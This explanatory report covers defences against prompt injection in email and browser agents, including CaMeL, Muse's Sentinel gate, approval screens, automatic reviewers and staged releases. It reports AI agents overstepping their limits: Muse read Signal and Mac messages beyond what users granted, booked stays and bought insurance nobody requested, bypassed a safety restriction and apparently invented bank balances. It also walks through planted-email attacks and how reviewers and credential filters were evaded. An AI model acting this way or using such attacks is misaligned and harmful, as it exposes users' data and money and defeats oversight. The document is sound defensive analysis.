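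In the paper's example, a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker has put text into those notes. Under the two-model pattern, the quarantined model reads the notes and may return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then carries out the plan exactly as written and sends the document to the attacker.

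CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the notes, it labels them with their source. Labels can also record who is allowed to read something.
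3. The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the two details. It has no tools and has to return each in the required format. The format check would reject a paragraph of instructions in place of an address, but it accepts the attacker's address, which looks like any other.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so it treats the address as untrusted too. The same applies to the document's name.
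5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the email goes out. The attacker's address isn't, so the interpreter stops the email and can ask the user to approve it.

The block doesn't depend on any model detecting the attack. The planted text has completely misled the quarantined model, and the privileged model has no indication that anything is wrong.

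The attacker could instead change the document's name and leave Bob's address alone. A policy that checks only the recipient would let the email through, and Bob would receive the wrong document. A stricter policy could check the document's label and block the email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the document. This would stop a confidential file but not a harmless wrong one.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test framework in which CAISI's best new attack usually succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But CaMeL doesn't complete every task. It writes its program before reading any mail, so it will struggle when the right next step depends on what the mail says.

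CaMeL's design is better evidence of its security than its benchmark score, since most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had good scores too. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text, because the policy applies to whatever the quarantined model returns. A reviewer should therefore spend less time trying new wordings and more time looking for mistakes in the interpreter and gaps in the policies.

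The policies are the weak point in practice. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of the questions they produce. Willison says he still has trouble with such policies after two decades of working on application security. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

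The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's device. The company that supplies the larger planning model would then never see the user's mail.

Companies have started to adopt the enforcement part of this idea. OpenShell checks an agent's outgoing requests against an organisation's rules. Nvidia says more than 100 organisations are working with the platform that includes OpenShell, and Biometric Update reports that SAP is building OpenShell into its products. But rules about where a request may go do less than CaMeL's labels, which also record where the request's data came from.

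### The designs of Muse and dots

Meta's Muse combines several of these measures. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Each user has a separate virtual machine in the cloud, divided into two zones. Muse and the programs it runs are in a closed container, and the more sensitive services run outside it. An attacker who gained full administrator rights inside the container would have only an ordinary user's rights on the surrounding machine.

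One of those services holds the user's real passwords and access tokens. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* explains that Muse works with substitutes, which the system replaces with the real credentials only when a request leaves the machine. For purchases, Stripe creates a single-use card number for each approved transaction, so an attacker who stole the number after the purchase could not use it. These protections would not stop Muse from buying the wrong thing.

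Every outgoing request also has to pass through a gate called Sentinel, which Muse can't override. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy permits the action and, if none does, asks the user. An attacker who fully controlled Muse would therefore have to find a harmful action that a policy already allowed.

Expansión's *Muse es capaz de actuar en tu nombre* (2026) and Gear Live (2026) call Sentinel a second agent, while AI Central calls it a process. The difference matters because, although ordinary software can guarantee that all traffic goes through Sentinel, an attacker might also be able to mislead any language model that then judges whether an action fits a policy. A reviewer should ask Meta which decisions involve a language model.

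A mailbox also contains credentials, such as one-time passcodes, and Muse has filters that remove them. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta paid $90,000 to someone who got past the filters with specially formatted text, and has since fixed the weakness. Filtering is less dependable than never handing over the secret, because the software has to recognise the secret in free text.

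Muse's virtual machine doesn't protect users from Meta. At launch, company policy restricted employees' access to the data, but the encryption didn't prevent them from reading it. Meta has announced a version in which only the user would hold the key, but it hasn't given a date for publishing the design or having it audited.

OpenAI's dots have their own cloud computers, and Digital Trends reported that they do background research through read-only connections. If OpenAI enforces this outside the model, a planted email can't make a dot send or delete anything through those connections during the research. The email could still introduce false information into the research, which the dot might then use in its next assignment. Read-only access to a mailbox also doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can open any web address.

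Notebookcheck describes a further problem in ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product that uses a browser in the cloud. After the user signs in to a site, the browser can stay signed in for later tasks. Anyone who obtains the file that keeps it signed in can enter the account without a password or a second check. A developer who hides the password from the model therefore has to protect that file just as carefully, and end the session when the task no longer needs it.

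### Hard limits and checks by another model

Products such as Muse combine limits that software enforces with checks that depend on a model's judgement. The software limits include withholding a permission or password from the agent. The model-based checks include a classifier that scans incoming text for signs of an attack and a second language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. Muse's model-based checks run outside its container, so a deceived Muse can't switch them off, but their judgements can still be unreliable.

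Model-based checks miss some cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model approves some actions, catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Nvidia tested an AI reviewer together with a hard limit, while other agents spent a total of nine hours trying to get permission to change a protected code repository. In 416 decisions, the reviewer wrongly approved one proposal that included that permission. OpenShell, which enforced the hard limit, rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the code was not changed.

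One error in 416 is a good rate for a reviewer, but an attacker needs only one error. The test also shows why the order matters, since the software could overrule the model but not vice versa. Nvidia's test of its own product was short, however, and doesn't show how OpenShell would do against skilled attackers with weeks to try.

Hard limits also fail, but for different reasons. Anthropic found that well-established isolation tools held up across its products, but its own software for controlling outgoing traffic failed in Cowork. In Claude Code, outsiders found three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. A gap in a hard limit lets the same attack through every time until a developer finds and closes it, whereas a detector with a 1% miss rate will probably stop most attacks tomorrow and still miss some next year.

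Model-based checks can also judge meaning, which hard limits can't. A hard limit can block every email to a new address, but only a model or a person can notice that an email to a familiar address makes no sense. Developers therefore have reason to use both, as long as they don't describe the model-based checks as a guarantee.

### One planted email, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested. An attacker controls one email in the user's inbox, which appears to come from Bob and gives a different address for him. The attacker wants the document but is also willing to do other harm. The table considers each layer separately and assumes the email has fooled the agent's model.

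| Layer | What it stops | What the email can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The whole attack, if it recognises the email | Everything, if it doesn't |
| Isolated machine | Access to the user's laptop and other customers' data | The document goes to the attacker |
| Hidden credentials | Theft of the email password | The document goes to the attacker from the user's account |
| Contact list | Email to the attacker's address, if it isn't on the list | Bob gets the wrong document or a false message. Data may leave through a web address |
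| Fixed plan | Extra actions, such as deleting messages | The document goes to the attacker, if the plan takes Bob's address from an email |
| Two models | Instructions to the model that controls the tools | The quarantined model supplies the attacker's address |
| CaMeL with a recipient policy | Sending to an untrusted address without approval | Bob gets the wrong document or a false message |
| Gate on outgoing actions | Any action that no policy covers, unless the user approves it | Any harmful action that a policy covers |

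Four of the layers don't stop the attacker from getting the document, which is the main goal. They are still worth having, because the attacker might have used the same email to target the laptop or the password instead. But a developer can't assume that combining layers makes the agent safe. An agent with an isolated machine, hidden credentials and a fixed plan would still send the document to the attacker. To stop this attack, the agent needs a limit on recipients.

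Even with every layer in place, Bob could receive a false message from the user's real account, unless a detector or the user noticed.

### Wrong messages that look right

Software can count an email's recipients, check their addresses and restrict attachments, but it has no general way to tell whether the user would have wanted to send its text. An email with false bank details has the same form as one with the correct details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model can still write a tampered reply containing instructions aimed at the user's colleagues or the agents that read their mail.

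Labeling data by its origin could narrow this gap. In Willison's explanation of CaMeL, a user wants to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes the reminder from her request, and only Bob's address comes from her mail. A policy could let such emails go to trusted recipients without approval, but require approval when any of the wording comes from a stranger. That would work well for reminders and holiday notices, but poorly for answering customers, because nearly every reply depends on what the customer wrote.

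Strict designs limit an agent most when its task is open-ended. An action selector can do only what its developer foresaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a database assistant that never reads its own results can't check whether it has answered the question. An always-on agent that manages an inbox has to decide what to do next based on the mail that arrives, which it can't do if its plan is fixed in advance.

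Containment can also make an agent more convenient. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default, the agent's requests for permission fell by 84%. This approach suits programming because much of the work stays inside one folder. An email agent mostly contacts other people, so its developer can't block all outside communication and has to decide which messages need someone's approval.

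## Asking the user before the agent acts

A developer can make an agent hold each email until the user approves it. @IT explains that Meta's Muse drafts replies from a user's Gmail account but doesn't send them until the user presses a button. Approval can catch attacks that software limits miss, because a person can tell whether a message makes sense. For example, a user who asked for an out-of-office reply wouldn't knowingly approve a resignation letter to the chief executive. But this works only if the user reads each request, and Anthropic's research suggests that many people don't.

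### How much one approval permits

Muse's users can approve an action once, for the current task, for a limited time, or always. Permissions can also separate reading from writing, or cover a single service or transaction, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). @IT warns that after a user chooses "always allow", later emails may go out without any check, and advises companies to have a person read every email sent in their name.

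ChatGPT's settings for connected apps control which actions need the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can ask before even reading from an app, ask only before making changes, or approve low-risk actions itself. For some apps, the user can let it do everything without asking. OpenAI lists sending an email, making a purchase and changing security settings among the actions that may need additional review. It doesn't offer "always allow" to members of company-managed accounts, or for actions that need an additional safety review.

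ChatGPT and OpenAI's always-on dots share these permissions, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* points out. A permission someone granted to save a click while chatting may therefore also apply when a dot is working alone.

Users can also write Custom Rules that set what a dot may do alone, what it must ask about and what it must never do (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*). Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling a dot that it may draft emails but must not send, forward or answer one until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients. Each message would need its own approval. The rule is sensible, but unlike a permission setting, it works only if the model follows it.

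Some products have the user carry out the most sensitive steps. Google's Gemini Spark asks before sending messages, changing data, buying things or submitting web forms, and may have the user take over the browser to enter a password or payment details (Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*). Dots leave password changes to the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes similar controls in a product the company has since withdrawn. The user took over to log in, and the agent captured no screenshots while she typed. On certain sites, a "watch mode" required her to supervise the agent. The agent can still misuse the account once the user has logged in, as it can when credentials are hidden from it.

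The model itself may also decide when to ask. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that this OpenAI model scored 94% in tests of whether it asked for confirmation when it should, and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. He worries that these results may not hold in situations nobody thought to test, or if the model started acting against its user. Planted text can make a model do so, so software outside the model should decide when approval is necessary, as Muse's Sentinel gate does.

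### What the user has to see

An approval screen for an email should show the full address of every recipient, including anyone copied in. It should also show the whole text, the real destination of every link, and attachments that the user can open. Ordinary software should take these details from the tool call. If the model writes the description instead, an attacker who has deceived the model may also control what the user reads before approving. Meta says that Muse's approval requests go to the user without passing through the model.

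The screen should also show where the instruction and the important details came from. Suppose an attacker's email has given the agent a false address for Bob, and the agent asks, "Send the project plan to Bob?" The user has no reason to refuse. If the screen shows the address, she may notice the attack, but only if she remembers Bob's real one. A note that the address came from an email that arrived this morning and doesn't match the one in her contacts would make the attack much easier to spot. CaMeL's labels record the information needed for such a note.

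Adwave's *Approvals & policies* describes an approval request that carries a warning if an email or web page influenced the action. This warning would be less useful in an email agent, because nearly every reply depends on someone else's email and users would soon learn to ignore it. The approval request should instead identify the particular address, figure or sentence that came from a stranger.

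Approval screens can leave out important details. Gumloop, which sells tools for building agents, tells customers that its approval requests show key details but not everything in the tool call, so a user who reads one carefully may still approve something she hasn't seen.

An agent can also mistake another instruction for approval. Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission* describes a complaint from a user who asked Gemini to draft an email, then typed "copy paste format" to get the draft as plain text. Gemini reportedly took this as confirmation and sent the email. This is a second-hand account of a single complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Developers can easily prevent it by requiring the user to press a separate button to send, so that the model never has to infer consent from the conversation.

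Approval should also apply only to the version the user saw. Slides from a UT Austin course recommend linking approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the exact action, so that any later change invalidates the approval. In Adwave's system, each approval covers only one action. If the user doesn't answer a request within 15 minutes, the request expires and the agent skips that action and continues.

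### Whether people read what they approve

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, but they must usually have read it first. Many users also avoided the requests. About half had created standing rules to allow certain commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions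 started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

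These results may not apply directly to email. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a real user. People can also probably spot an odd message to their own boss more easily than they can work out what a command does. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it was explaining why it would stop asking users by default. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Meta has less reason to exaggerate the problem, since Muse relies on approval, but its executives told Axios that people may approve requests reflexively if the agent asks about every small action.

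### Forty messages a day

Suppose an agent proposes 40 messages a day, and one in 1,000 is malicious. The user reviews 14,600 messages a year, of which 14.6 on average are malicious. The table shows what happens if she catches 90%, 50% or 10% of the malicious ones. The last column assumes that each message independently has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious.

| Share of malicious messages caught | Stopped in a year | Sent in a year | Chance of sending at least one |
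|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.1 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 50% | 7.3 | 7.3 | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 13.1 | Almost 100% |

Even a very good reviewer will probably approve a malicious message within a year. To average only one every ten years, she would have to catch 99.3% of the malicious messages. At 15 seconds per message, she would spend about 61 hours a year reading, mostly to confirm that nothing was wrong. If she were as inattentive as the paid testers, she would approve about 12.6 malicious messages a year.

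The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real rate depends on how often people attack the user and how well the model resists. If the rate were one in 10,000, a careless reviewer who caught only 10% of malicious messages would send about 1.3 of them a year, slightly fewer than the careful reviewer in the table. Developers therefore can't use approval to make up for a model that resists attacks poorly. Attackers may also write messages that look ordinary, which would lower the share that even a careful reviewer catches.

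### Approval when the user is away

People buy always-on agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that OpenAI promotes dots as bringing the user finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". If a dot has a message to send while the user is asleep, it must either delay the job until they wake up or send the message without anyone checking it.

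In its instructions for Gemini Spark, Google calls active supervision the most important protection against risk, but it lets a user run up to 15 tasks at once. It also warns that a user may not be able to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while she is offline. Even a task that seems finished may need watching. After Muse added up figures from a month of emails for @IT, it kept monitoring the mailbox and sent a warning about an unrelated unanswered message.

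Developers reply that a second model can check the agent's actions and ask the user only about the risky ones. When an action could affect accounts or share information, OpenAI's check for dots, called auto-review, compares it with the user's instructions and the company's safety requirements. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

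### How well a second model chooses

In the original design of Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines that action again more carefully. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two checks together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. The second check also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, which lowered auto mode's catch rate from 93% to the 83% that Anthropic reports. Both catch rates come from only 52 real cases, so auto mode's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

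The reviewer can see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue the reviewer into approving an action, and planted text can't reach the reviewer directly. For the same reason, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. In the example of Bob's false address, it would see a request to send Bob a document and a tool call that sends the document to an address, but not whether the agent found that address in the user's contacts or in the attacker's email. A reviewer for an email agent would need CaMeL's labels, or something similar, to tell the two apart.

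In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up work as permission to overwrite its history. Email agents could easily have the same problem, since "deal with Bob's request" might or might not include permission to send him a contract.

The reviewer still did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default (Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*).

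Results from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

For an email agent, a reviewer's results against deliberate attacks matter more than its everyday record, which mostly reflects honest mistakes. Google DeepMind (2026), which has built a live monitor for Gemini Spark, reports that most flagged events come from agents misunderstanding their users or being overeager. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen auto mode's reviewer, the reviewer's miss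 rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also had the company Trajectory Labs run 72 planted attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so this test shows very little about how much the reviewer helped. A reviewer's effect is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test, which might do better.

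These results justify using an automatic reviewer, but they don't show that the reviewer can safely decide which emails an agent may send without asking the user. Anthropic is extending auto mode to other apps, but it says its published figures are specific to Claude Code. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Asking users for confirmation did not eliminate misaligned outcomes in OpenAI's tests. In difficult simulated workplaces with the default confirmation policy, OpenAI classified 3% of GPT-6 Astra's outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Tom's Guide.

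### Blocking, asking and waiting

Suppose an automatic reviewer checks the 40 messages a day that the agent proposes, catching 89% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 0.4% of the rest. These rates come from separate tests of programming tasks, so they are only illustrative. The reviewer would flag about 71 messages a year, so the user would see a question about once every five days. About 13 of those messages, nearly one in five, would be malicious. She would have much more reason to read these questions than to read requests that are almost always harmless.

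The result also depends on what the reviewer does with a flagged message. If it blocks every flagged message, about 1.6 malicious messages a year get through, and the user loses about 58 legitimate ones unless the agent finds another way to do the task. If it asks the user instead, and she catches 90% of the malicious messages it flags, 2.9 get through. If she catches only half of them, 8.1 get through, which is more than if there were no reviewer and she caught half of all malicious messages. Asking only about flagged messages therefore helps only if users pay much more attention when the agent asks less often. It seems likely that they do, but this needs testing with email.

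Anthropic has partly avoided this problem in Claude Code, where auto mode blocks risky actions and lets Claude look for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To carry one out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An email agent could have similar rules for passwords and sign-in links.

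For the remaining risky messages, an always-on agent can prepare a draft and wait for approval. Custom Rules can't lift the read-only limit on a dot's background research, but the dot can propose a message afterwards. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. He only had to answer one question, and the invoice could wait until he had time to read it.

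## Releasing in stages, watching and repairing

In a staged release, a developer starts an agent with few users or few powers and widens access as evidence comes in. During the agent's first months with customers, the developer learns things that tests can't show, such as what people ask it to do and what strangers send them. If few people have the agent then, its failures do less damage while the developer repairs it. Companies that sell email and browser agents have staged their releases to very different degrees.

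### Who got each agent first

| Product | First users | Early limits on its powers | What the developer said about wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Paying subscribers | Asked before purchases. The user had to supervise it on certain sites | Companies and schools would follow within weeks |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | No access to financial, adult or piracy sites. Asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data | Attack success rates should first come "much closer to zero" |
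| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | Paying subscribers with a Mac | Could not run code in the browser or download files | Versions for other devices would follow |
| Muse, September 2026 | Any adult in the United States, with a free tier | Held drafted emails until the user approved them | Smart glasses would follow soon |
| Dots, September 2026 | Pro and Business Premium subscribers | Read-only background research. Left password changes to the user | No plan announced |

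Google also limits what its agent, Gemini Spark, can do without approval. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's dots have automatic safeguards, which can pause or stop a dot's work if they detect malicious instructions.

Offering an agent only to subscribers limits the number of users, and payment records make abusive users easier to identify. But paying doesn't make users better at spotting planted instructions, and people on the most expensive plans may well have more valuable mailboxes than average.

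Anthropic started with the smallest group. Its *Piloting Claude in Chrome* asked for trusted testers whose work wasn't sensitive and advised them to keep the browser extension away from financial, legal and medical sites. The company had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test without the safeguards, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's mail without asking.

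Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He described Anthropic's approach as the most open-eyed he had seen, but he expected it to fail because ordinary users can't be relied on to make good decisions about these risks. Choosing 1,000 informed volunteers partly answers this objection, but it doesn't protect the people whose emails to those volunteers Claude can read.

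### How Anthropic widened access

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the extension went from 1,000 users to 10,000 on 16 September 2025, three weeks after its launch. The remaining Max subscribers on the waiting list got it on 29 September, all Max subscribers on 24 November, and all paying customers on 18 December.

When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it cited improved test results, in which 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a "meaningful risk". The first two expansions came before it published those results. The condition Anthropic had set in August, "much closer to zero", isn't a number, so nobody can say whether 1.4% met it. A developer that wants to bind its later decisions to a condition has to name the test and the figure before the pilot starts.

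Claude gained new abilities as more people got access to it. In September the extension became able to keep working on long tasks while the user looked at another tab. In November it gained scheduled tasks, and users could approve a whole plan once and let Claude carry it out. If harm had increased after one of these steps, Anthropic would have had trouble telling whether the new users or the new abilities had caused it. Changing one at a time would be slower but would make the results easier to interpret.

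Anthropic announced the last step in the second half of 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. All paying customers already had the beta, so the larger change was that Claude gained Claude Code's auto mode, which users can switch off.

Anthropic supported the decision with tests using stronger attacks from professional testers. With all its current safeguards, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic also ran the stronger attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards it had in November 2025, and 16.7% succeeded, about twelve times the 1.4% that had supported that month's expansion. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in their attacks, grading and model settings. Still, once better attacks existed, the product that Max subscribers received in November was much easier to attack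 than the published figure suggested. Future attacks may likewise succeed against Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even though none did in the 2026 tests.

A small pilot also can't show that successful attacks will be rare after a wide release. Suppose none of 1,000 pilot users suffers a successful attack. By the rule of three, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 people among 10 million users. Attackers also have little reason to target a product that only 1,000 people use. A pilot is therefore better for finding an agent's own mistakes than for measuring how well it resists attacks, and developers still need to hire attackers to measure that resistance.

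### Muse from delay to launch

Meta's employees were among the first users of Muse, starting in early 2026. Sheasha admits that giving it access to their inboxes and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". The company also had Muse attacked by other AI agents and by researchers in a private bounty programme.

Meta delayed Muse's April launch because it wanted more time for security. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said the extra work had helped Muse "cross the threshold" of minimum safety for a release, according to BOL News, which drew on Reuters. He added that nobody could guarantee Muse would never make a mistake.

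The delay counts in Meta's favour, because it gave competitors about five extra months. But outsiders can't check whether a product has met a threshold unless they know what it is. The published attack success rates for the Muse Spark model dated from April and didn't cover the finished agent, so they couldn't show whether the agent had become more resistant to attacks during the delay.

Staff were still reporting failures in the week of the launch. When one employee asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it reportedly bypassed its safety restrictions and exposed a user's personal iCloud photos. Another had it watch web pages for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing a page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without telling him, and sometimes switched the monitoring off. A third employee, however, had found Muse so helpful on a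 three-week honeymoon that it seemed like "the third participant".

A few anecdotes can't show how often Muse failed, and every large product launches with known bugs. The iCloud report is more serious than the others because it describes a safety restriction that failed. Release reviewers would need to know whether that restriction was enforced by ordinary software or only by an instruction to the model, and whether Meta had repaired it before launch. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about the specific problems.

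Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, through its own app and WhatsApp, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) reports that by 16 September Meta was expanding a trial in which Muse makes phone calls for its user. Meta had also tested passing some calls to human contractors, so any list of where a user's information can go would include them.

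By mid-November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and about a quarter of account holders used it daily. After a similar period, Anthropic's browser extension had reached all Max subscribers, a much smaller group.

### What went wrong with Muse

On 18 November Reuters published an investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. None of the incidents it describes involved text planted by an attacker, so they provide almost no evidence of how well Muse resists prompt injection, and a developer who had tested only for prompt injection would have missed them all.

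Some of the incidents involved excessive access. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she didn't remember connecting. Reuters then tested whether Muse could read Signal messages on different devices, with help from Signal's employees and the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. On an Android phone, Muse read them through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it read them by combining screenshots with Apple's tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

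IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Signal's encryption still worked. Muse read messages already visible on the device. The users had granted the permissions during setup, but someone who lets an agent see notifications may not realise that this includes the text of private messages from every app.

A public warning had come in September. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., said that Muse had copied 187,000 lines of his messages from his Mac although he had left its full disk access switched off, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) covered the complaint on the 28th.

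Excessive access also makes prompt injection easier. If Muse reads notifications, anyone who can message the user can send it text to read, even through apps the user never chose to connect. Reuters didn't test this, but it follows from how the agent works.

In other incidents, Muse seems to have invented content. While discussing fishing weather with an employee, it mentioned the balances of two bank accounts, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. He had never told it about any bank account and feared that it was sending him someone else's details. Colleagues received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. Muse offered to contact the seller of a coffee table for one colleague, who called the exchange "not my conversation".

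*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions. He said that when Muse has nothing to report, it appears to make something up, often about money or security. If he is right, the fault came partly from a product decision to have Muse start conversations, and Meta could switch that off without retraining the model.

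Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other users. An invented balance is confusing and may frighten someone into doing something foolish, but a real one would be far more serious, because it would mean that the separation between users' accounts had failed. Meta should be able to find out by searching its records for the source of each figure, and publishing the result would reassure people more than a general statement.

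Muse also took actions that cost money and that nobody had requested. One employee said it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly enrolled his dog in an insurance plan at $888 a month instead of $200. An approval requirement should have prevented both. The reports don't establish whether Muse failed to ask for approval, the user had given broad permission earlier, or the user approved a misleading summary, and each of these would need a different repair.

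### The replies of Meta and Apple

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said that Muse can enter other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant, and that many of the suspected mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations (content the model made up) that Meta had already addressed. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* adds that, according to Meta, employees try versions of Muse that the public doesn't have.

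That last point is fair, since companies let staff use unfinished versions to find faults. But it can't explain everything, because Aten doesn't work for Meta, and neither do the people at Signal and AI Now who reproduced the access to messages, presumably with the public version.

Two dozen posts can't show whether the incidents were isolated, because nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse or how many of them report the problems they see. Meta could settle this by publishing a rate, such as confirmed unrequested actions per million tasks.

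The claim that Meta had addressed the hallucinations deserves some caution. In late September a member of the Muse team told a user on social media that a similar problem was a temporary glitch and that the team had fixed it the same day. The employee posted about the bank balances in November, so either the September fix was incomplete or a related fault appeared later.

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, called it "technologically reckless" to release agents with such wide access to people's devices. She wants app developers to have a standard way to mark an app as closed to agents, and she wants AI companies to respect that mark and operating systems to enforce it. This would protect the people at the other end of a conversation, who have no say in what permissions their friends grant.

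Apple acted first, sharply restricting developers' use of accessibility tools and adding permissions meant for agents in the second test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November. This effectively closed the route that Reuters had identified on Macs. But Apple said permissions users had already granted would stay in force, so people who set up Muse earlier seem to remain exposed until they withdraw them. Google said Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications, but that it was considering giving them more control.

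The case shows that a launch can depend on other companies' software. Meta had isolated each Muse agent in its own cloud virtual machine, but that doesn't limit what the Muse app may collect from the user's phone and laptop.

### OpenClaw and software nobody can recall

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can download, run and alter. OpenClaw's makers can't offer it to 1,000 people first, because anyone can pass on the code once it is public, and they can't recall it. When they repair a flaw, each user has to install the new version, and altered copies may never get the fix.

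A company that runs its agent on its own servers has much more control over it, which let Superhuman and Microsoft protect all their customers at once after researchers reported leaks. The nearest equivalent for OpenClaw would be for companies that supply language models to refuse requests from vulnerable copies. But that would hurt people who use the agent safely and wouldn't affect anyone who runs a model on their own computer.

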